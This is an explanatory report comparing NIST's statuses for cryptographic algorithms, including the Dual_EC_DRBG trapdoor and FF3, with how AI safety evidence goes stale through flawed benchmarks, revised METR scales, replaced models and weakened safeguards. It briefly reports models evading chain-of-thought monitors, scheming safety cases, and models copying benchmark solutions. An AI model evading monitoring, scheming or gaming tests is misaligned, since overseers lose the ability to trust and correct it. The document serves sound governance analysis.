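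Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can take one block of output and try all 65,536 values of its missing bits, which gives a list of candidates for the point sQ. Multiplying the right candidate by d gives dsQ = sP, whose x-coordinate is the generator's next state. A little more output shows which candidate was right. From then on they can predict every bit, including any keys the software makes.

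Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, presented this attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007, using a point Q they had generated themselves. They did not accuse anyone of planting a trapdoor. Nobody can feasibly work out d from the official points, but whoever chose the points could have picked d first.

| Date | Event | Status of Dual_EC_DRBG |
|---|---|---|
| June 2006 | NIST publishes SP 800-90 | Approved |
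| August 2007 | Shumow and Ferguson describe the possible trapdoor | Approved |
| January 2011 | Barker and Roginsky publish the first edition of SP 800-131A | Acceptable |
| 5 September 2013 | Newspapers report on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor | Acceptable |
| Later in September 2013 | NIST strongly advises against using the generator and reopens its specification for comment | Acceptable |
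| 21 April 2014 | NIST drops the generator from a new draft and urges users to switch | Acceptable |
| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final specification without it | No longer approved |
| November 2015 | Barker and Roginsky publish Revision 1 of SP 800-131A | Disallowed |

The generator stayed approved for seven years and ten months after the 2007 presentation. NIST advised against using it after six years, but for more than two years after that advice, an agency that consulted only SP 800-131A would have found it listed as acceptable.

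The mathematics had not changed since 2007, but the 2013 leaks added evidence of intent. The *New York Times* reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Nobody has published d, so the trapdoor remains strongly suspected but unproven.

Keeping Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007 had little benefit, since it was far slower than the other three generators in SP 800-90 and cryptographers had reported in 2006 that its output was slightly biased. NIST could still have argued that the trapdoor was possible rather than known, and that SP 800-90 let implementers generate their own points. In 2011 Barker and Roginsky could have deprecated the generator, as they did signing with 1024-bit RSA keys because of a modest extra risk, but they graded it as acceptable. Experts who reviewed the episode for NIST in 2014 said it should be able to assess the NSA's advice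 for itself and reject it when necessary.

Leaving the status unchanged also affected people who had never chosen the generator. The software company RSA Security had made it the default in a toolkit for developers and did not tell customers to stop using it until September 2013. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers showed that somebody had replaced the point Q in the firewalls' copy of Dual_EC_DRBG, which would let anyone who knew the matching d decrypt private network traffic.

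### FF3, 2016 to 2025

NIST approved FF3, the second format-preserving mode in SP 800-38G, in March 2016. In April 2017 it announced that FF3 was no longer suitable for general use, after Betül Durak and Serge Vaudenay had found an attack that was practical when the set of possible inputs was small.

FF3 scrambles its input in eight rounds. Each round mixes in the round number and part of a "tweak", a public value that makes the same input encrypt differently in different records. The mixing was so simple that an attacker who could influence the tweak could choose two tweaks such that the first four rounds under one were identical to the last four under the other. By comparing encryptions under the two, the attacker could work out how FF3 encrypted every possible input under either tweak without learning the key.

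NIST first tried to repair FF3. A draft from February 2019 shortened the tweak, which blocked the attack, and required at least a million possible inputs. In 2021 Tim Beyne published a different attack that also worked on the repaired version, and NIST dropped FF3 from its next draft, in February 2025. Barker and Roginsky had already listed FF3 as disallowed in the 2024 draft of SP 800-131A, without it ever having been deprecated.

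A deprecated status might have suited some users. A company that encrypted long account numbers and kept outsiders away from the tweak was at little risk from the 2017 attack. But most buyers of a payment system cannot tell who controls its tweaks, so they could not have judged the risk. They could also switch to FF1, another mode in SP 800-38G, which the attack did not break. Users of Dual_EC_DRBG could likewise switch to any of the other three generators. Withdrawing an algorithm without notice is much easier when another approved algorithm does the same job.

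### What Anthropic showed in November 2026

NIST has no such easy replacement for ML-KEM, its standard for establishing keys. In March 2025 it chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup and planned to finish that standard in 2027. The findings Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 therefore concerned an algorithm that would be hard to withdraw quickly.

ML-KEM and the signature scheme ML-DSA both rely on the difficulty of a problem called learning with errors. The problem is to find a secret list of numbers, given a large table of public numbers and the results of multiplying the table by the secret and adding a small random error to each result. School algebra would recover the secret if there were no errors, but with them the best known attacks have to search a lattice, a grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the work grows exponentially with the size of the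 problem.

An ordinary table for the smallest version, ML-KEM-512, would contain 512 × 512 = 262,144 numbers. ML-KEM instead builds its table from four blocks of 256 numbers, each of which determines a quarter of the table. Cryptographers call this a structured lattice, with block length n = 256 and rank k = 2 (two rows of two blocks). The largest version, ML-KEM-1024, has the same block length and k = 4. The structure makes the scheme much faster but also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

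Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that exploits it. The paper's title, as quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), limits the result to "Module Lattices of Small Rank". The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, explains this limit in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). If the rank stays fixed, the running time grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, which is called quasi-polynomial.

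As a simplified example, an attack that takes n^(log₂ n) steps, where n is the block length, needs 256^8 = 2^64 steps at n = 256 and 512^9 = 2^81 at n = 512. Doubling the block length from 256 to 512 therefore multiplies the attacker's work by about 131,000. With an exponential attack that takes 2^n steps, it would multiply the work by 2^256.

The real attack needs far more operations than the example because its exponent also grows with the rank. Even on assumptions that favour the attacker, CIRG estimates that 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions. The attack would have to become more than 2^872 times faster to match the 2^128 operations needed to try every AES-128 key.

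The standards' design also helps the defender, because they reach higher security by raising the rank k and keeping n at 256, whereas the attack gains its advantage as n grows. The quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai, says the practical effect may depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the extra computation that a higher rank requires.

### How far the evidence goes

Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but it still counted ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key algorithms. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the company as calling the result "a limited signal that weaknesses in structured lattices could be found in the future". Anthropic had tried to extend the method into a practical attack on widely used schemes and failed.

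The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the block pattern. CIRG agreed that the papers were meaningful evidence for such systems. It also reported that Anthropic had found no better attack on these systems, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one because its value depends on how hard the searchers tried. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

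CIRG's assessment also has limits. Some members received the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needs. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon, but could not say whether those improvements will make the actual standards easier to break. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices, which run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI.

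Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. Writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) says in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography. MeriTalk reports that researchers at Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the web's infrastructure, expected the attack to need quantum hardware far beyond any that exists.

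### The official response

NIST announced no change of status for either standard. In a statement on 3 December it expressed continued confidence in them, and the federal deadlines for adopting post-quantum algorithms stayed in place. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre also left its migration guidance unchanged, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. That guidance asks organisations to finish planning by 2028, move high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the transition by 2035.

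On 2 December the NSA went further and urged owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up. The Block reports that the agency told them to prioritise the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, its own list of approved algorithms. The suite includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA only in their largest sizes. For signing firmware, which the NSA singled out as hard to update later, it also includes two schemes based on hash functions, so buyers can avoid lattice-based schemes there. The NSA's advice does not change any NIST status, because SP 800-131A does not normally cover national security systems.

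The NSA, the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued their joint statement on the same day. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the statement does not name the cryptography affected by AI companies' discoveries. Some readers assumed that it meant the lattice result, but the statement does not confirm this. An agency could not use the statement to decide which of its algorithms to examine.

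The joint statement said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's separate notice described the discoveries, together with quantum computing, as "a significant threat". ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presents this as a disagreement. It also quotes Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam, who thinks the joint statement is about today's attackers and the NSA's notice is about recorded traffic that adversaries may decrypt later. His explanation is plausible, but neither statement makes this distinction.

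### Status and confidence

A status is a decision about what agencies may do, and NIST can change it on a particular day. Confidence in an algorithm's security also takes into account attacks that nobody has found yet, and it can rise or fall slightly with each new paper.

An algorithm's security strength depends only on the best known attack, so it doesn't measure how confident people are in the algorithm. The new quantum method is much slower than earlier attacks on ML-KEM-512, so the strength estimate is unchanged. An algorithm's strength and status can therefore both stay the same while informed people trust it less.

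Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that weakening the mathematical assumption behind a standard does not necessarily break the standard, and that even a formally verified proof may not have the security consequences people attribute to it.

NIST has no status for an algorithm that is acceptable but newly in doubt. The nearest is deprecated, but giving ML-DSA that status would mislead people. Revision 2 still lists signing with 2048-bit RSA keys as acceptable, so ML-DSA would look worse than the algorithm it is meant to replace. CIRG warned that delaying the transition would prolong reliance on systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs.

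Lower confidence can still influence choices that the status leaves open. CIRG advised adopters to use the highest security level each application can support, to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations, and to design systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. Moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 doubles the data that the two sides exchange, from 1,568 to 3,136 bytes. The extra data matters little for most web connections but may matter a lot for a battery-powered sensor. Both versions are approved, so an agency that looked only at the status would have no reason to choose ML-KEM-1024.

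A separate grade for doubt would have its own problems, because many doubts turn out to be mistaken. In April 2024 Yilei Chen, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, posted a paper claiming a fast quantum attack on some lattice problems. Schneier (2024) recounts in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that reviewers found a fatal flaw in it. The flaw came to light about a week after the paper, so NIST would have had to apply the grade and remove it within days, possibly after some buyers had cancelled orders. But for Dual_EC_DRBG, the same grade in 2007 could have warned users six years before NIST did.

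## How AI safety evidence loses its standing today

Anyone can look up an algorithm's status in SP 800-131A, though the status can lag behind doubts about the algorithm. People who rely on a safety test of an AI model have no such document. They have to find out for themselves that the test was faulty, its scale was revised or exceeded, the developer replaced the model, or a safeguard now works less well, all four of which happened in 2026.

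### Faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each comes from a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to repair the code without seeing the tests used to check its repair.

This test measures capability. It matters to safety when a developer cites a model's weak programming as part of the evidence that the model cannot do something dangerous, such as attacking a computer network without help. An error that understates the model's capability then makes the safety claim look stronger than it is.

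OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One is that many of the tests reject correct answers. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a detail the problem never mentioned. For example, one problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features nobody had asked for.

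The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones its model found hard. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, and that is a minimum because the audit left out 362 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so their remaining failures may be weak evidence of their limits.

The other reason is contamination, meaning models had seen the questions or answers in training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included a detail that the problem did not state but that appears in the release notes of Django, a web framework.

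Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while overly strict tests make it look less capable. Overly strict tests are the more dangerous of the two for an argument that a model cannot do something. Nobody can subtract one error from the other, because both vary from model to model.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, also adopted it for its public dashboard, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* states that one aim is to "ground AI safety discussions". In July 2026, less than five months after making the recommendation, OpenAI withdrew it in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

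| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 |
| Best score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Problems examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Problems judged broken | 82 | 200 by AI agents with a human check, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The best model on Pro solved about 587 of the 731 problems. If 200 are broken, only 531 are sound, so at least 56 of its passes came from broken problems. With the engineers' count of 249, the number is at least 105. Some of these passes are probably undeserved. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, so incomplete repairs can pass. Copying is another cause of undeserved passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company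 that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI uses results like these in its deployment decisions and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. It does not list which past decisions or safety claims relied on either benchmark.

Epoch AI, a research institute that runs many benchmarks itself, now marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". An earlier Epoch review called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low", and Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives an estimate of 5 to 10%, well below the minimum from OpenAI's audit. Epoch continues to publish the scores, so the label falls somewhere between valid and invalid, but the page does not define it. Readers cannot tell whether a flawed benchmark is still good enough to compare two models or to show that a model has improved.

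### Revised and outrun scales

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it. METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

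The 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends heavily on the slope β. With h at 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours if β is 1 but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure included a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve flatter than the data warranted. Correcting this on 3 March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons (METR, 2026). The correction slightly strengthened safety arguments that a model usually fails at very long tasks, which use the 50% horizon, and weakened arguments that it is unreliable on shorter tasks, which use the 80% horizon.

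Other choices that METR could reasonably have made would move the figures further, particularly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

- With all tasks included, its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, it was 7 hours 11 minutes.
- When METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

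The second result looks absurd, since the altered record is strictly better than the real one. It happens because a few odd failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to drop to 50%. METR found that most reasonable choices gave results within its published confidence intervals, which are wide. But if a safety claim requires a horizon of less than ten hours, whether the evidence supports it would depend on the analyst's choices.

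The current suite also has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. None is longer than 30 hours. According to the suite's January 2026 release notes, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

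That notice is unusually precise because it marks only part of the scale as unreliable. A two-hour horizon for an older model is unaffected. A very high figure can still show that a model is highly capable, but it cannot establish an upper limit on what the model can do, which an argument from inability requires.

METR also keeps a dated list of changes and lets readers see both the current series and the one it replaced, so anyone who checks the page can trace a correction. But a developer's safety report that copied a figure in February does not change when METR corrects the figure, and the report's readers may never learn of the correction.

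Benchmarks other than METR's suite also saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that many quickly stop distinguishing between the best models.

### Replaced models

The models used in a test can go out of use even when the test is sound and its scale hasn't changed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with hazardous laboratory skills. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled a procedure for producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

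Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A developer might cite this result as evidence that a chatbot gives novices little practical help with biological weapons.

The trial was weaker evidence for this than it looks, even on the day it ended. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Mid-2025 models seem to have given some help, and probably did not make success more than about 2.6 times as likely.

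The models and their users have changed since then. The trial began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available to participants on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the newest models had little time to affect the results. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Two days later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its tracking page.

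The participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. More experienced users might get more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, and that policy should not rest on "a static determination based on current models".

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, sensibly holds that a dated result remains evidence about the system researchers tested. It rejects any fixed discount for age, because a newer model may do no better on one task and cross an important threshold on another. On this view, the trial can still support a claim about mid-2025 models used by beginners. To extend that claim to a 2026 model, a developer would need a further argument, such as a comparison showing that the new model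 is no better at the same laboratory questions.

One of the audit's examples shows how hard it is to keep track. It compares GPT-4o's score of 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5's 74.9%, and warns that the two evaluations used different prompts and tools. By the time the audit appeared in July 2026, OpenAI had told developers to stop reporting scores on that benchmark.

### Weakened safeguards

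Some safety arguments accept that a model could do harm and rely on a safeguard to prevent it, such as monitoring the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. In September 2026 OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by Gizmodo. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Evidence that monitoring worked on an earlier model therefore doesn't automatically apply to a new one, even if the monitoring software is identical.

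### When developers have to look again

Developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with ageing evidence by requiring new tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that they specify when to run evaluations, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

Some early rules tied new tests to the growth of the model. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of 2023 called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 set the thresholds at a fourfold increase or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation.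 The time limits matter more for old evidence than the compute thresholds, because a result can go stale while the underlying model stays the same.

Later editions have changed in different ways. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions commit the company to evaluate regularly but set no fixed interval. OpenAI's April 2025 edition requires a new assessment if deployment conditions change so much that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, for instance because OpenAI releases a model's weights. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

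The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has the most detailed rules. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model that explains why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include changes in the model's capabilities or use, serious incidents, and developments that undermine earlier evaluations or greatly improve evaluation methods.

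That last example would cover a benchmark audit or a correction like METR's, if the report relied on the affected result and the damage was material. It would also cover better elicitation.

Signatories must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed since the last report or another exception applies. The exception for unchanged models is a weak point, because METR's correction and OpenAI's audits changed the value of evidence about models that had not changed. The general duty to update still applies in such cases, but it depends on the developer noticing the problem and judging it serious enough.

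In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI promises to update the document as its processes and the legal requirements change. These updates keep the rules current, but they don't set how long a test result stays valid.

None of these rules gives a piece of evidence a status between valid and invalid, or a date on which it stops counting. Their intervals apply to reports and rounds of testing. A developer that misses a six-month update has broken a commitment, but the test results in its last report keep the same standing.

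*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a preprint that compares AI governance with aviation, claims that no current instrument of AI governance specifies when it becomes stale, and that the default is "implicit permanent validity". This is too strong for the EU Code, which lists grounds for reopening an assessment, but the preprint identifies a real difference in who has to prove what. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for the software tools used to build and check aircraft systems, a tool's approval lapses after a relevant change unless the applicant shows that it still holds. Under the EU Code, an assessment stands until the developer has reason to doubt it.

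If a developer reused the laboratory trial for a new model and the result stood by default, critics would need evidence that the new model helps novices more than the tested one. Under a rule like aviation's, the developer would have to show that it does not.

### Dynamic safety cases

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, a December 2024 paper by Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, proposed a more systematic way to reopen safety arguments. Engineers in other industries usually write a safety case before a system goes into use and seldom revise it. Cârlan and colleagues argued that this would not work for AI because the models, their surroundings and the understanding of their risks keep changing.

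One research proposal borrows two tools from work on self-driving cars: a safety argument written so that a computer can check how its claims and evidence fit together, and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits attached to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its limit, the software flags the claims that depend on it, and people decide whether to revise the argument or restrict the system. The researchers demonstrated this on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. One indicator might be the model's success rate on a set of hacking exercises, measured again whenever someone improves its tools.

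This would have caught only some of the failures described above. A rising score would trigger an indicator, but a score that was too low because of faulty tests would trigger one only if the case also recorded which benchmark it depended on and somebody watched for news about that benchmark.

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming shows why a limit is useful. The case argued that the company's models were not yet able to scheme, which means pursuing their own goals while hiding them from the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that situational awareness, and some of the abilities behind stealth, also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore building abilities that could undermine its own argument. The external reviewers recommend that anyone assessing such a case ask how long it is meant to stay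 valid, and why. They also want the case to explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

Keeping a large safety case up to date would take a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the obstacles as too much incoming data, the difficulty of revising arguments automatically when a model's behaviour changes, and a lack of common standards. Human reviewers could also start ignoring alerts if minor changes triggered them daily.

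*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also calls for continuous re-certification and names the underlying question "temporal validity". The most complete proposal so far is *R-BED*, a preprint by Srivastava, an independent researcher, dated 5 November 2026. It has four statuses for evidence, as well as review dates and expiry. Each record names the exact configuration tested, including the model, its instructions, its tools and its permissions, and lists what the result depends on. A change then invalidates only the evidence that depends on what changed.

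One of Srivastava's example claims concerns an AI agent that handles customer refunds. A check on the company's server rejects refunds above the limit, whatever the model writes, so the company's tests of that check can keep their standing if it replaces the model. But the company would have to repeat its tests of how often the model misjudges a refund request.

Srivastava states that nobody has tested empirically whether the scheme works, and his worked example is synthetic. He also leaves open how long each kind of evidence should last before it expires. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* leaves this open too. Its framework helps decide which results deserve a review and is explicitly "not a validated expiry schedule".

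## The four statuses applied to AI safety evidence

The scheme below appears to be the first published attempt to apply NIST's four statuses to AI safety evidence. No regulator or developer uses it, but it borrows from existing proposals for putting dates and conditions on test results.

Srivastava's proposal, with its review and expiry dates, comes closest. For claims with serious consequences, each record must also list the events that would invalidate the evidence. The effect of a change to the system depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on the part that changed. Some changes have no effect, some require a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, and some require a new test.

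In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) propose a validity window for every evaluation score. Crowdsourced ratings might be valid for weeks, a controlled human study for months and a mathematical proof indefinitely. Expired evidence drops to a minimum reliability that means "uncertain, not disproved". So if a safety test showed that a model could not do something, the result's expiry is not evidence that the model now can. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, a governance document should name the events and the time limit that require a new check, and the person who must start it.

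### Relying on a result and consulting it

Applying protection corresponds to relying on a safety result to justify a new decision, such as releasing a model, giving it new tools or opening it to more users. Processing protected information corresponds to consulting the result to audit a past decision.

Suppose a developer tests a model in January and cites the result when it releases the model in March. After an accident in November, a regulator asks whether the release was justified. The regulator needs the January result, even if it is outdated, because it shows what the developer knew. But by November the same result may be useless for justifying a release to ten times as many users.

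The comparison is imperfect because signing a contract takes a moment, while a released model stays available. If the release counted as a single decision, a developer could release a model on the last day its evidence was acceptable and keep it in service for years. A better comparison is a web server, which encrypts each new connection, so a ban on an algorithm applies even to a server the agency installed long before. Keeping a model in service should likewise count as relying on the evidence every day. Once the evidence was no longer acceptable, the developer would have to produce newer evidence, restrict the model or withdraw it.

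### What each status permits

| Status | What the result may support | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | New decisions about the tested system, under the tested conditions | Nobody has to accept a known weakness, but the developer must keep to the conditions |
| Deprecated | New decisions, if somebody first examines the known weakness and records why the risk is tolerable | A named person or body that answers for the people exposed |
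| Disallowed | No new decisions | Nobody may accept it |
| Legacy use | Only the audit of a past decision | The auditor, who must check that the record is genuine |

NIST's pairing rule carries over to AI safety evidence. Consulting a result is acceptable while the result is acceptable or deprecated for new decisions, and becomes legacy use once the result is disallowed for them.

A result with the status "acceptable" needs a precise scope. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a safety case to state where it is valid, such as in one deployment with particular safety measures. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) recommends treating certification as "perishable". It also asks for the exact service and the test date, because a product's name is not enough.

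The deprecated status is harder to apply because AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the data owner, who decides whether to accept the risk in Barker and Roginsky's 2024 draft. A dangerous model can harm people who have never dealt with its developer and cannot accept the risk for themselves. The nearest equivalent is a regulator or another public body that acts for them. Where no such body has the power to decide, a named executive could accept the risk and publish the reasons, but this is weaker because the developer profits from the release.

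The decision should also be in writing, to avoid the gap in Revision 2 that lets an organisation comply without noticing the deprecated status.

For legacy use, the auditor needs assurance that nobody has changed the record since the decision. A developer under investigation has a motive to alter its old files to look better. To make such changes detectable, the developer could deposit a hash of the test results and transcripts with an outside body at the time of the test, as the records office in the 2009 contract example logged a hash of the signed file. Unlike an old signature, which can still be verified, an old test may be impossible to rerun because the provider may have retired the model. The auditor then has only the records, so the developer should keep the full transcripts as well as the score.

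### A worked example with invented numbers

The model's figures in this example are invented. On 1 January, testers find that the model reliably completes tasks that take a human expert 2 hours. The developer argues that the model cannot do serious harm until it reliably completes 8-hour tasks, so the safety limit is 8 hours. The margin is two doublings, from 2 hours to 8.

If better elicitation doubles the same model's task length every 6 months, the length after t months is 2 × 2^(t/6) hours, or 4 hours at month 6 and 8 hours at month 12. The developer decides in advance that the result is acceptable while at least one doubling of margin remains, so it is acceptable for 6 months, then deprecated until month 12 and disallowed afterwards.

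If the margin is m doublings and each takes D months, the result becomes deprecated after (m − 1) × D months and disallowed after m × D months.

The developer keeps one doubling in reserve because the testers may have missed some of the model's ability on the first day. The online post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends such a buffer for this reason and to give a laboratory some months of warning before a model reaches the real threshold.

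In month 2 the developer repeats the test with newer prompts and tools. On the expected trend the model would complete 2.5-hour tasks, but it completes 3.2-hour tasks, which fits task length doubling every 3 months. The result will now become deprecated at month 3 and disallowed at month 6. The table compares these grades with a plain status that changes only when the model reaches the limit.

| Month | Task length, doubling every 6 months | Graded status | Plain status | Task length, doubling every 3 months | Graded status | Plain status |
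|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 hours | Acceptable | Valid | 2.0 hours | Acceptable | Valid |
| 2 | 2.5 hours | Acceptable | Valid | 3.2 hours | Acceptable | Valid |
| 4 | 3.2 hours | Acceptable | Valid | 5.0 hours | Deprecated | Valid |
| 8 | 5.0 hours | Deprecated | Valid | 12.7 hours | Disallowed | Invalid |
| 13 | 9.0 hours | Disallowed | Invalid | 40.3 hours | Disallowed | Invalid |

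On the faster trend, the result is still clearly valid at month 4, although the model will reach the limit two months later. A customer about to sign a one-year contract would learn from the deprecated status that the evidence will not last that long.

The dates depend on the re-test. Without it, the developer would still expect the result to become deprecated at month 6. On the faster trend, the model reaches 8 hours that same month, so the warning would come too late. *The AI Evaluability Gap* observes that evidence about AI may become obsolete in months or even weeks, while similar evidence in older fields would last for years. A developer should therefore re-test well before the first date and use better elicitation, since repeating the old prompts would not measure the trend.

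One re-test is also weak evidence of a trend. The difference of about 26% between 2.5 and 3.2 hours is only slightly larger than METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered some time horizons by up to 20%. If the first measurement should have been 2.5 hours instead of 2, the original disallowed date would move from month 12 to month 10 even if the trend had not changed. The cautious course is to adopt the earlier dates provisionally and test again soon.

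The margin also depends on what success rate "reliably" means. If it means 80%, then on the curve METR fits to its results, with the slope β equal to 1, a model that reliably succeeds at 2-hour tasks also succeeds at 8-hour tasks half the time. That may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, in which case there was no margin from the start. The developer has to set the limit at the success rate that would make the model dangerous.

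The same result can also have different statuses depending on how the model is released. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when the evidence expires. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot take them back. Anyone who downloads them in month 4 can still use them in month 12, with the prompts and tools available by then. As with encrypted traffic that an adversary has recorded, the protection must last as long as the danger does. The 2-hour result would therefore be disallowed from the first day as evidence for publishing the weights, unless the developer could show that elicitation would stop improving before the model reached 8 hours.

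### A test that turns out to be flawed

A published flaw can quickly change a result's status, as the attack on FF3 changed that algorithm's. The right status depends on the direction of the error and the claim the result is used to support.

If a test rejects correct answers, as many of the tests OpenAI audited did, a low score is disallowed as evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a high score is still good evidence that the model has it. If a test is contaminated, a high score is weak evidence of the ability, but a low score is still evidence against it. SHA-1 has different statuses for different uses for a similar reason.

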